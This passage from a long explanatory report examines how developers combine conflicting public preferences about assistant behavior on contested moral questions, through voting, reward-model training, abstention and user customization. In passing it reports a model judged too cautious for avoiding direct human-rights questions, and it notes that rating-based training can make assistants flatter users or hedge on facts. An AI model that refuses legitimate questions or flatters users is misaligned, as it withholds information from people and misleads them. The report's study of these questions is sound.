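| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% |

The 70% for medical advice is lower than the 72% minimum among Democrats, Republicans and independents because Konya and colleagues also checked other divisions, such as age and religion. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. Whenever the researchers asked about a set of guidelines both before and after participants judged its clauses, support was higher afterward.

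OpenAI reports that a small group in each session opposed restricting an assistant's answers and was outvoted. The check across demographic groups could not protect these people if they were spread among the parties, religions and age groups, because they would be a small minority in each one. A method that grouped people by their opinions might have identified them as a separate group and let them block the guidelines.

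Konya and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare each clause with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model found no conflicts but rated between 73% and 87% of the comparisons neutral. This is weak evidence that the majority's guidelines left everyone's rights intact, especially since people disagree about whether an assistant's refusal to answer affects anyone's rights.

When people vote on suggestions separately, incompatible suggestions can each win a majority. In one vaccine session, the researchers asked 273 participants what an assistant should do when vaccine information is widely debated. An estimated 55% agreed that it should rely heavily on sources such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US agency. Giving the best sources for both sides and "just steer clear of the topic" each had the same estimated level of agreement. An assistant cannot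 rely on an agency's information while avoiding the subject, but if the estimates are accurate, at least 10% of participants agreed that it should do both.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle questions that must be decided without consensus. They suggest that in such cases a simple count of approvals could replace the search for agreement across groups. For rule R, that would mean a majority vote.

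### Training as an unannounced vote

Developers also combine people's preferences when they train a model on human ratings, whether or not they think of this as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict which of two a rater will prefer. The standard formula is:

chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

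If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer scores one point higher, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the collected choices as well as possible, then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula does not include who made each choice, so one set of scores represents all raters, even when they disagree.

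In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this procedure combines raters' differing preferences according to the Borda count, a voting method. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third none.

The Borda count can reject an option that a majority ranks first. Suppose the 560 supporters of rule R like a verdict best, laying out both sides without one second, and declining to discuss the subject least. The 440 opponents prefer laying out both sides, then declining, then a verdict. The points are:

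| Behavior | Points from the 560 | Points from the 440 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1,120 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Both sides, no verdict | 560 | 880 | 1,440 |
| Decline | 0 | 440 | 440 |

A verdict would beat either alternative by 560 to 440 in a direct vote. But if raters compared every pair equally often, laying out both sides would get the highest score in training. The verdict would get the highest score if the developer left out answers that decline, even though declining is nobody's favorite behavior.

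This outcome is not obviously worse than a majority vote. The 560 get their second choice and the 440 get their first, so nobody gets the behavior they like least. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, say the lesson of the proof is that training already applies a voting rule, often unintentionally, and not that the Borda count is bad. They suggest that some models seem like a "safe average" partly because of how training combines ratings, not only because developers deliberately made them cautious.

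An and Du warn that pooling can dilute a preference that a large group holds strongly. It can also erase rare but important preferences. For example, if 2% of raters dislike tables because their screen readers handle them badly, their choices will barely affect the scores. People who understand the pooling method could also use their comparisons to influence the result.

Waldron's answer to someone who loses a vote does not work here. A user who dislikes the model's behavior usually had no vote, and the raters may not have known they were helping to decide a contested question.

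The comparison with voting is limited because voters usually choose from a fixed list, whereas a language model can produce countless answers and keeps changing as training continues. An and Du therefore treat theorems about elections as warnings that may not carry over exactly. Researchers have also proposed ways to preserve more of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range can indicate that people's judgments differ. Others design the training objective to imitate a voting rule that the developer has chosen openly, which makes it harder for the developer to avoid defending that choice.

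### What averaging leaves out of CoVal

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, lets researchers see some of what is lost when they combine people's views. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, 2026) built it from OpenAI's August 2025 study. Participants ranked answers to each prompt and rated six criteria for a good answer, from −10 for something the model should avoid to +10 for something it should do. They could also add their own criteria, which other participants did not see.

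After removing unusable entries, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they published in two versions. CoVal-full contains all the criteria, including those that conflict, with an average of 15.4 per prompt. CoVal-core contains up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with one another. Language models helped merge and select these criteria, and people reviewed the results.

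In one example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In CoVal-full, participants favored a clear moral objection but also a neutral tone that does not scold the user. CoVal-core omits both criteria but keeps the advice to warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men.

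Another prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man married to several women) in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion is that the response include relevant Islamic context, and another is that it leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core set calls for a neutral tone, cited facts and some discussion of gender equality, but does not mention Islam. Someone who saw only the core set would not know that participants had disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

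Hitzig and colleagues say CoVal-core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. Its averages take account of how strongly people feel, so it is not a strict majority vote. But a participant can rate every criterion +10 or −10, whereas quadratic voting would limit how many she could rate so strongly. On average, only about 17 participants contributed to each prompt's criteria, so a view that is common in one country could easily be missing.

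To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, most of them from the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the full set matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and scores based on the core set matched it on 76%. However, each new answer was a revision of the one that the original participants had liked best. The test did not compare that answer with alternatives that a minority preferred, so it could not measure how well the core set represents people who wanted something quite different.

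The scores were also less accurate for individuals. When participants preferred one of two answers, they favored the higher-scoring one only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model trained to satisfy these criteria might therefore match the crowd's average ranking fairly well but still often give a particular user the answer she likes less.

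## Having the model abstain on contested questions

A developer can have its assistant abstain from taking a side, whether or not a majority would allow it to take one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a form of abstention their default on contested moral and political questions.

### Three ways to abstain

Suppose a user asks, "Should euthanasia be legal?" An assistant could withhold its verdict in any of these ways:

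| Form | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Refusing the topic | "I can't discuss euthanasia. You may want to look for other sources." |
| Giving facts but no verdict | "Euthanasia is legal in the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, where doctors must follow rules about who qualifies." |
| Laying out the main views | "Supporters argue that people should be free to avoid suffering at the end of life. Opponents argue that killing a patient is always wrong, or that sick and disabled people would feel pressure to agree to it." |

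These roughly match refusal, avoidance and reasonable pluralism in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025). A refusal is easy to understand, but it frustrates users and can keep people from information they need, such as their rights as members of a minority. If a model refuses only the questions that suit one side, its overall behavior is biased even though no single refusal takes a position.

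Stating a fact can also seem like taking a side. When someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, replying that the current share is 30% may sound like approval of that figure. Laying out the main views gives the user the most information, but the answers are long and the model has to choose which views to include.

### The case for abstention

Readers of a newspaper columnist who argues for legal euthanasia can easily find another columnist who disagrees, but a popular assistant may give its verdict to many millions of people who ask. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which politically biased models influenced people's opinions and decisions. They add that models can influence even people who know about the bias.

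A small effect could matter if it always pushed in the same direction. In a referendum with 10 million voters who would otherwise split 51% to 49%, an assistant that changed the minds of just over 100,000 people in the majority would reverse the result. Human advisers influence voters too, but they disagree with one another, so their effects partly cancel out.

Abstention also leaves the decision to citizens. Waldron defended majority voting as giving everyone's view equal weight. If an assistant gave verdicts, the few people who decided them would have far more influence than other voters, though each would still have one vote. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people with opposed convictions and are expected to keep their own out of their work.

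However, the argument from scale applies to anything an assistant does, including abstaining. If hearing both sides of every question made people slightly less willing to change existing laws, for example, that effect would also reach millions of people. The argument is also stronger against opinions an assistant volunteers than against those a user requests, because someone who asks for an opinion at least knows she is getting one.

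### Deciding which questions are contested

Someone has to decide which questions the assistant should abstain on. OpenAI treats euthanasia as contested and slavery as settled, and few people today would object. But if a question counted as contested whenever the public was divided, slavery would have been a contested question in the United States in 1850. A factual question would also count as contested whenever enough people believed something false. Agreement among experts is a better test for factual questions, but no group of experts can settle whether euthanasia should be legal.

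Anthropic's constitution calls for reticence mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This covers abortion but not the shape of the Earth. But someone must still judge who counts as reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls intentionally left the word vague.

Some of these judgments are easy to overlook because most people share them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day and the correct answer begins "Absolutely!" Most Americans would agree, but some object to the holiday, and OpenAI decided that their objection did not make the question contested. The post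 calls the Model Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and also cites its rules against praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups.

Fisher and colleagues made the same kind of judgment when they tested models. They wrote 48 questions from the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet laid out several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, which the researchers considered too cautious. Expecting a direct answer seems right for the ban on slavery, but the declaration also includes rights to seek asylum and to paid holidays, and voters still disagree about how far those rights should go.

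### Choosing which views to present

After a developer decides that a question is contested, the assistant still has to select, order and describe the views. On euthanasia, it might include the religious argument that only God may end a life, or leave it out because many users don't share its premise. It also has to choose between terms such as "assisted dying" and "assisted suicide", and people on opposite sides tend to prefer different ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* raises this problem with OpenAI's rules and objects to the implication that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

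Giving opposing views equal space is misleading when the evidence strongly favors one of them. Suppose an assistant gives one paragraph to the evidence that human activity is warming the planet and another to people who deny it. A reader could easily conclude that scientists are evenly divided. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposed views as equals can make weak claims look credible. They add that some political viewpoints may have better information available than others, so a model that tries to treat two viewpoints equally may have to use worse sources for one of them.

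A developer can reduce this problem by separating the factual parts of a question from the parts that depend on values. The assistant would say plainly what is causing global warming, but lay out the arguments on whether to tax carbon. OpenAI's distinction between factual and moral questions permits this. The distinction is harder to apply when researchers disagree about the facts, as they do about whether the death penalty deters murder. The assistant then has to describe how strong the evidence is, and one side may see even an accurate description as biased.

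### Tasks that require a choice

An assistant that only answers questions can always avoid taking a side, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user, often has to act in a way that favors one. If a user tells an agent to order lunch for a meeting, the agent must either include meat or leave it out, although people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. It could ask the user, but someone who hands over a long task does not want to answer dozens of questions, so the developer still needs a default.

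An image generator has a similar problem when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, because it has to give the doctor an apparent age, sex and skin color. The developer can have it vary these between pictures, but must then decide how often each kind of doctor should appear. Matching a country's doctors may produce a different mix from matching its whole population, and people disagree about which is fairer.

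A model can withhold moral judgment on a contested activity and still contribute to it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company, and the correct response provides the plan without asking the user to justify the business ethically.

Other tasks consist entirely of giving verdicts. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested how well models classify the political slant of news articles. The models frequently labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. Their accuracy was only 19.2% on "Far Left" content and 2.0% on "Far Right" content. A developer that used such a model to check its assistant's answers might find a leftward slant in neutral answers and push them to the right.

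### Abstention and rule R

In the invented population, abstention gives the 440 opponents of rule R what they want and denies the 560 supporters what they want. Abstention therefore cannot be neutral on rule R, even if it is neutral on euthanasia.

Laying out the main views would probably disappoint fewer people than refusing the topic. Of the same 1,000 people, 730 want the assistant to present the main arguments on each side, and 560 want a verdict. Those numbers add up to 1,290, so at least 290 people must want both. An assistant that only presents the arguments would not give them the verdict they want.

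A defender of abstention can reply that the two groups have different things at stake. A supporter of rule R who gets no verdict can still read the arguments and make up her own mind, or ask a friend. But an opponent who worries that the assistant will sway an election cannot protect himself by ignoring its verdicts, because other voters will still hear them. This reply depends on how much one user's conversations affect other people, which a later section examines.

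### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, even in theory. Their main reasons are:

- Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly.
- The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, held by moderates.
- Doing nothing favors the stronger side. Where euthanasia is illegal, for example, silence could help the people who want to keep it that way.
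- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or know for certain what its designers intended.

They also give technical reasons. Training data and the people who rate answers have political leanings, which a model can pick up. Because a model's output is partly random, even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a slanted answer.

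Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Occasional slanted answers do not make neutrality on average worthless, just as several heads in a row do not make a fair coin biased. Whether silence favors the stronger side depends on what the assistant would otherwise have said. If it would have endorsed that side, its silence helps the weaker one.

Even if complete neutrality is impossible, neutrality "can be a matter of degree", as the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote. Fisher and colleagues quote him and propose eight ways to approximate it. Besides the three forms of abstention, a developer could label slanted answers as slanted or publish a description of the model's leanings, like the nutrition label on food. It could also require the model to be consistent, so that it tells people where to register to vote whether they live in a liberal or a conservative state, and answers questions about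 Donald Trump the same way it answers questions about Barack Obama.

One of their eight approximations has the model give everyone the same answer, and another has it mirror each user's own politics. A model that moves closer to one moves away from the other, so a developer must decide what kind of neutrality it wants before it can measure progress.

Fisher and colleagues also discuss a narrower claim that may withstand their objections. A developer could say it chose abstention for reasons that do not assume either side is right about euthanasia, such as respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. The justification would then be neutral even if the effects were not. It would still rely on values that some people reject, but someone on either side of the euthanasia debate could accept it.

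### The rules developers use now

OpenAI has moved away from refusal. When it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm, according to the announcement reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy.

OpenAI published its latest version on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style because the company thinks style should adapt to each user's preferences, language and culture. The model should still set objectivity aside only when a user explicitly asks, and should not infer such a request from what the user seems to want to hear.

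*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes one of the new examples of how this should work. A user who once described herself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer describes the ruling and gives the arguments of both its supporters and its critics. The bad answer states that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

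The blogger complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism fits this example, because the bad answer is openly partisan. A harder case would have two answers that both quote supporters and critics but give one side its best arguments and the other its worst.

OpenAI has also promised not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions in ChatGPT. The promise does not cover other companies that build on its models.

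Anthropic's constitution contains similar guidance. Claude should use neutral rather than loaded terms and be able to make the best case for a position in words its supporters would accept. If a user asks for its opinion on a hot-button issue, Claude can politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. The constitution also warns against false balance, so Claude should state clear evidence plainly even when some people will not like it.

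### Measuring even-handedness

Fisher and colleagues asked four models 150 political questions, each worded in 20 ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o laid out several views in 99.3% of its answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without disclosing it in 8.1% of cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 20.8%.

GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own. When two people checked a sample of 15 answers from each set of questions, the agreement rate was 75%, so small differences between the models mean little. The results are also dated, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

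Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users, rather than a model, judge political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed people pairs of answers without naming the models that wrote them. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans. Participants, including many Democrats, judged nearly all the models to be significantly left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

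Stanford's business school reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

The low rating for OpenAI's models is compatible with GPT-4o's 99.3%, because the two studies used different questions and measured different things. Fisher and colleagues recorded whether an answer presented several views, while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured how the answer came across. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one through its wording or the order of its arguments.

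Westwood and his coauthors caution, however, that people may see accurate information as slanted, and they do not recommend judging models by perceptions alone. All their participants were in the United States, and an answer that seems left-leaning there could seem moderate or conservative in a country where most people hold different views.

The researchers also tested the simple remedy of instructing the models to be neutral. The models' answers became more ambivalent, and participants rated them as more neutral. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This supports the claim that developers can make a model more neutral, at least in users' eyes, without retraining it.

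Ambivalence is appropriate when someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, but not when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall notes that the Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but has not explained how to define or measure that. A developer that optimized for neutrality using only users' ratings might teach its model to hedge about established facts. It could guard against this by testing factual questions separately and checking whether the instruction to be neutral makes the answers less accurate.

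## Letting each user set the behavior within limits

Cross-group agreement, majority voting and abstention all lead to one behavior for everyone, while customization lets each user choose. Users can turn on the assistant's verdicts on contested moral questions or leave them off, and the developer enforces only the limits that no setting can change. In the invented population, all 1,000 people can get the rule they want by setting it themselves. A majority vote satisfies 560 of them, and the current defaults of OpenAI and Anthropic satisfy 440.

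### The case for individual choice

In defending majority voting, Waldron assumed that people need a common decision. If each person can choose for herself, there are no losers who need a reason to accept the result.

Letting each user choose also avoids several problems with voting. The developer no longer has to measure how strongly people feel about rule R or decide which countries belong in the electorate. Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose votes formed a cycle, each get their first choice. Someone who changes her mind can change the setting without waiting for another vote. Users whose screen readers handle tables badly can tell the assistant not to use tables, even if pooled training might have erased that preference.

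Another argument for letting users set a model's behavior is autonomy. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, suggest that controlling a model's behavior can give people a sense that the technology is theirs. They point to a similar argument that people should choose what they see on social media, even if others would find it offensive, with exceptions only for the most harmful and illegal material. The argument from autonomy seems especially strong when someone uses an assistant in private to think through a hard decision.

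Customization also reduces people's need to trust the developer's moral judgment. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Individual settings let users make many of these judgments themselves, although the company still chooses the defaults and the limits.

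The case assumes that people care only about their own assistants. Someone might oppose rule R because he fears that verdicts will sway an election, or that other people will set their assistants to flatter them. Changing the settings on his own assistant does little about either fear. A later section covers how much one user's settings affect other people.

Rule R concerns whether the assistant gives a verdict. A developer could instead let users choose which verdict it gives, for instance by having it argue from a Catholic or a libertarian viewpoint. But a supporter of rule R who wants a second opinion would not get one from an assistant that repeats the position she picked.

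### From OpenAI's 2023 essay to the Model Spec

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* appeared on February 16, 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT launched, when users were sharing answers they considered biased or offensive. The essay proposed improving the default behavior, letting people customize it within "hard bounds," and seeking public input on both the defaults and the bounds.

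OpenAI wrote that an assistant should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society". The company accepted that this would mean allowing answers that other people, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with. It also warned that extreme customization could enable misuse and produce assistants that mindlessly amplify what people already believe. It still favored customization, mainly because making all the decisions itself, or building one system for everyone, would break its charter's commitment to avoid concentrating power unduly.

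In this plan, customization reduced the number of questions that the public had to answer together, leaving mainly the defaults and the limits. The experiments that OpenAI funded later that year were about those questions.

The Model Spec turned the plan into a ranking of instructions. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that most of the document consisted of guidelines that users and developers could override within limits set by platform-level rules. In September 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI renamed the top level "root" and placed it above the system level, which had previously had the same authority. This made it clearer which rules nobody could change in a conversation.

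A user can change only the lowest two of the five levels. She needs an explicit instruction to change user-level defaults such as objectivity, while context or past conversations are enough to change guidelines such as tone. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to give users the most freedom and avoid paternalism. Reserve on moral questions is a user-level default, so a supporter of rule R has to ask plainly for verdicts. She can do so only where the company deploying the model permits it, since that company's instructions outrank hers. OpenAI expects companies that restrict their users too much to suffer from competition, but this does little to help an employee who has to use the assistant her employer bought.

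OpenAI complicates this with a commitment that customization and personalization in ChatGPT "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Taken literally, this would stop a user from overriding objectivity through her settings, although other passages let her do so by explicit instruction. OpenAI probably means that a personality preset or a remembered detail should not weaken objectivity without the user's knowledge, but the wording leaves this unclear.

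ChatGPT's personalization is also narrower than the 2023 essay's promise that users could define their AI's values. The menu options described in OpenAI's release notes affect only style. A user who wants ChatGPT to treat moral questions differently presumably has to write the instruction herself.

### The risks and limits that Kirk and colleagues describe

The usual alternative to personalization, a single model shared by all users, still reflects somebody's preferences, and the user is rarely one of the people who supplied them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that developers already fit models to the few workers who rate answers during training, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the ratings data, and in another about 20 workers supplied roughly 80%. These projects date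 from the early years of training on human ratings, so the figures may not describe current practice.

Kirk and colleagues separate three things a model might adapt to: a user's preferences about style, facts about the user, and the user's values. Disagreements like the one over rule R belong mostly with values. Their 2024 paper then pairs the benefits of personalization with risks that often come from the same features:

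| Possible benefit to the user | Paired risk |
|---|---|
| Answers that meet her needs better | Dependence on the assistant |
| Respect for her ethical beliefs and culture | Reinforcement of her existing biases |
| More control over the technology | Profiling based on assumptions about her |
| A feeling of being understood | Treating the assistant as a person and confiding too much |

Kirk and colleagues built this list from earlier catalogs of harms and from research on social media and recommender systems. They did not estimate how likely or how severe each effect is, so the list cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In an Oxford Internet Institute announcement, Vidgen said that personalized models feel like an obvious win, "but that's true only up to a point".

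The researchers propose three layers of control to limit personalization. Laws come first and prohibit personalizing a model to produce material such as incitement to genocide or child abuse content. Companies then add their own restrictions. One company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Users then decide how the model behaves within those limits.

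The second layer can bring the original dispute back. The 2023 paper gives the example that a company might require several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether to legalize cannabis. A company could likewise decide that no user may turn on verdicts. Customization settles the disagreement over rule R only if the company first agrees to leave the matter to users.

Kirk and colleagues also suggest how philosophers might draw the line. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, so users could personalize a model as long as this harmed nobody else. OpenAI restricts users more than Mill's principle would allow. In October 2025 it added a root-level section that discourages language likely to increase a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if she sees it as a companion. An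 adult who wants that kind of relationship cannot choose it, even though she is the main person at risk.

### Written instructions and memory

The simplest way to personalize a model is to give it more text to read. A language model writes a reply piece by piece. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far:

p(next word | text so far)

Kirk and colleagues define personalized alignment by adding the user to this formula:

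p(next word | text so far, user)

A written instruction lets a user set the model's behavior without further training. If a user saves the sentence "Give me your own view when I ask about moral questions", the product can place it at the start of each new conversation, which makes the model more likely to give its own view. A personality preset can work the same way, except that the developer writes the text and the user picks it from a menu.

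A product with memory stores details from a user's earlier conversations, or searches those conversations for relevant passages, and adds these to the text the model reads. This is easier now that models can take in enough text at once to include a long user profile. But the user did not write these remarks as instructions, so they are a less certain guide to what the user wants. A user who once mentioned going to church may or may not want religious arguments in an answer about euthanasia.

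OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long, the system keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still use. A preference the user stated early on could disappear unless the product stores it separately.

### Training that takes account of the user

A developer can also change what the model learns to aim for. Ordinary training on human ratings uses one score for all users, r(prompt, answer). Suppose three people rate four ways of answering the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" on a scale from 0 to 10:

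| Answer | Dana | Eli | Farah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain verdict with reasons | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 |
| The arguments on each side | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Questions that help the user decide | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| The arguments with a vague hint of a verdict | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The vague answer has the highest average rating, although it is nobody's favorite. It also wins under the Borda count, which pooled training resembles, with 6 points to the others' 5, 4 and 3. In a direct vote, it beats each of the others by two to one. It wins because it is everyone's second choice, and it would be a sensible pick if the three people had to share one answer. But if each person could have a different answer, they would all get one they rate 9.

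To make that possible, researchers include the user in the reward:

r(prompt, answer, user)

One person supplies far too few ratings to train a whole reward model. Researchers therefore learn most of it from everyone's data and fit only a small part to the individual. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), all users share a function that turns each answer into a short list of features, and each user has her own weights on those features. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, similarly combine several base rewards:

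r(prompt, answer, user) = w₁ × r₁(prompt, answer) + w₂ × r₂(prompt, answer) + …

The base rewards r₁ and r₂ are the same for everyone, but each user has their own weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose r₁ measures directness and r₂ measures balance. A plain verdict scores 9 for directness and 2 for balance, and a list of arguments scores 2 and 9. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the verdict gets a total of 7.6 and the list gets 3.4. For a user with the opposite weights, the totals are reversed.

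If a user prefers the verdict in this example, her weight on directness must be larger than her weight on balance, and further choices narrow down the ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 responses from a user are enough to infer her reward. The method assumes that people's preferences vary along only a few dimensions. If someone judges answers by whether they respect her religion's teaching, and no mix of the base rewards captures that, no set of weights will represent her preferences.

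*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a more flexible procedure. The system compresses a user's choices between pairs of answers into a short list of numbers, called z, which the reward model uses to score each answer. During training, the language model receives many values of z and learns to produce answers that score well for each one. For a new user, the system estimates z from some labeled comparisons and runs the model with that value.

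*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a similar method to counter ordinary training's tendency to favor majority preferences. The model learns to behave differently for different users, so the method can handle preferences that are hard to put into words. But it is less transparent, because a user can read and correct a written instruction but can't tell from a list of numbers what the system has concluded.

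Oversight also becomes harder. Kirk and colleagues warn that many versions of a model may be less transparent than one. A developer that trains this way must check that its limits hold for every value of z, including combinations of preferences that no tester has tried.

### How faithfully models follow a user's settings

A setting is useful only if the model follows it. There is good evidence that models can adapt to what a person wants. Shenfeld and colleagues had people compare personalized answers with GPT-4o's default answers, and people preferred the personalized ones 67% of the time. Answers chosen without regard to the user would be expected to win about half the time. The default still won or tied in about a third of the comparisons, and the defaults of later models may be harder to beat.

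This test measured which answer people liked, not whether the model followed a value they had stated. A person who has asked the model not to give verdicts may still like an answer that contains one, especially if she agrees with it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall came closer to testing a value setting by instructing models to be neutral. The instruction had an effect in the right direction, but users' ratings could not show whether the models applied it consistently or only where slant was easy to notice.

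*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a test in which the right answer depends on the user. Each item contains a question, a user profile, an answer that follows criteria drawn from the profile and an answer that violates them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher. Passing does not guarantee good behavior, because the answers an assistant writes may differ in subtler ways. The paper therefore also examines whether reward models that do well on the test produce better results when developers use them to select answers or to train a language model.

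CoVal found that scores based on the crowd's criteria predicted individuals' choices only modestly better than chance, which is a reason for caution. Personal criteria might predict them better, but the result shows that a system has to learn a lot about a person before it can satisfy her.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. It reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but noted that part of the gain came from judging older models by rules written after their release. The scenarios test OpenAI's rules, including those on when to obey a user. The results do not show that a model will always withhold verdicts from a user who has turned them off, for example when she asks the same question five different ways in a long conversation about her dying father.

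### Settled values and passing wishes

The autonomy argument is strongest when a setting reflects what a person really wants. But Kirk and colleagues describe preferences and values as inherently unstable and hard to define precisely. A user may turn on verdicts out of curiosity and never think about the setting again.

Defenders of customization can reasonably reply that if people's opinions are unsettled, a vote will reflect those unsettled opinions and bind everyone to the result. With customization, a user who regrets a setting can reverse it on her own. The developer can make this easier by occasionally showing her the setting and asking whether she still wants it.

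A harder case is someone who wants protection from her own later wishes. The opponents of rule R want the assistant to withhold its verdict even when asked. One of them might worry that at a difficult moment she will ask what the assistant thinks and defer to the answer. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire like hers, about one's other desires, a second-order desire.

OpenAI's scheme may not let her act on it. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If a saved setting counts as a user instruction, she can cancel it by saying "Forget my settings and tell me what you think." A developer could offer a lock that takes a day to remove, much as some gambling sites let customers exclude themselves. Without something like this, customization fully satisfies supporters of rule R but only partly satisfies its opponents.

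### Inferred preferences

A system that infers preferences spares people the trouble of setting them and could satisfy more people than a single default. Suppose a developer can tell which opinion group each of the 1,000 people belongs to, and turns verdicts on for group A and off for group B. This matches the wishes of 480 people in group A and 320 in group B, a total of 800, compared with 560 under a majority vote.

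The other 200 people get the wrong behavior because they resemble people who disagree with them. Unlike people who lose a vote, they had no say, and they may not know that the system has made a choice for them. A developer is likely to rely on such guesses for new users, about whom it has no data. Kirk and colleagues mention grouping users with like-minded people as one remedy, so a new user would start with other people's preferences.

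Inferences about values can be crude even when they draw on a person's own words. Kirk and colleagues describe a project that used a language model to build numerical profiles of speakers' values. Its creators took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence. They also took making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity, though many parents do this only because they want a night's sleep.

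Even when a system correctly infers what a person prefers, the person may not endorse that preference. A user who argues with her assistant about abortion every evening evidently enjoys the arguments, but she may think they are bad for her. Kirk and colleagues say they do not claim that personalization will produce results users would endorse on reflection, particularly when the system learns from behavior instead of asking.

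Asking for ratings only partly solves this. A user can rate only the answers she sees, so if she approves of several one-sided answers, the system will show her more of them, and she may never get to rate a balanced one. Kirk and colleagues expect ratings to reinforce this kind of selection more than passive observation does, but passive observation carries greater risks of profiling and loss of privacy. A user who clicks thumbs-up may also not realize she is changing how the assistant handles moral questions.

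These problems are a reason to let users set value-related behavior themselves rather than have the system infer what they want. OpenAI takes roughly this approach by requiring an explicit instruction to change objectivity. For rule R, both the 200 people the system misclassified and the 800 whose wishes it guessed correctly would then keep the default until they chose otherwise.

### Personal data and effort

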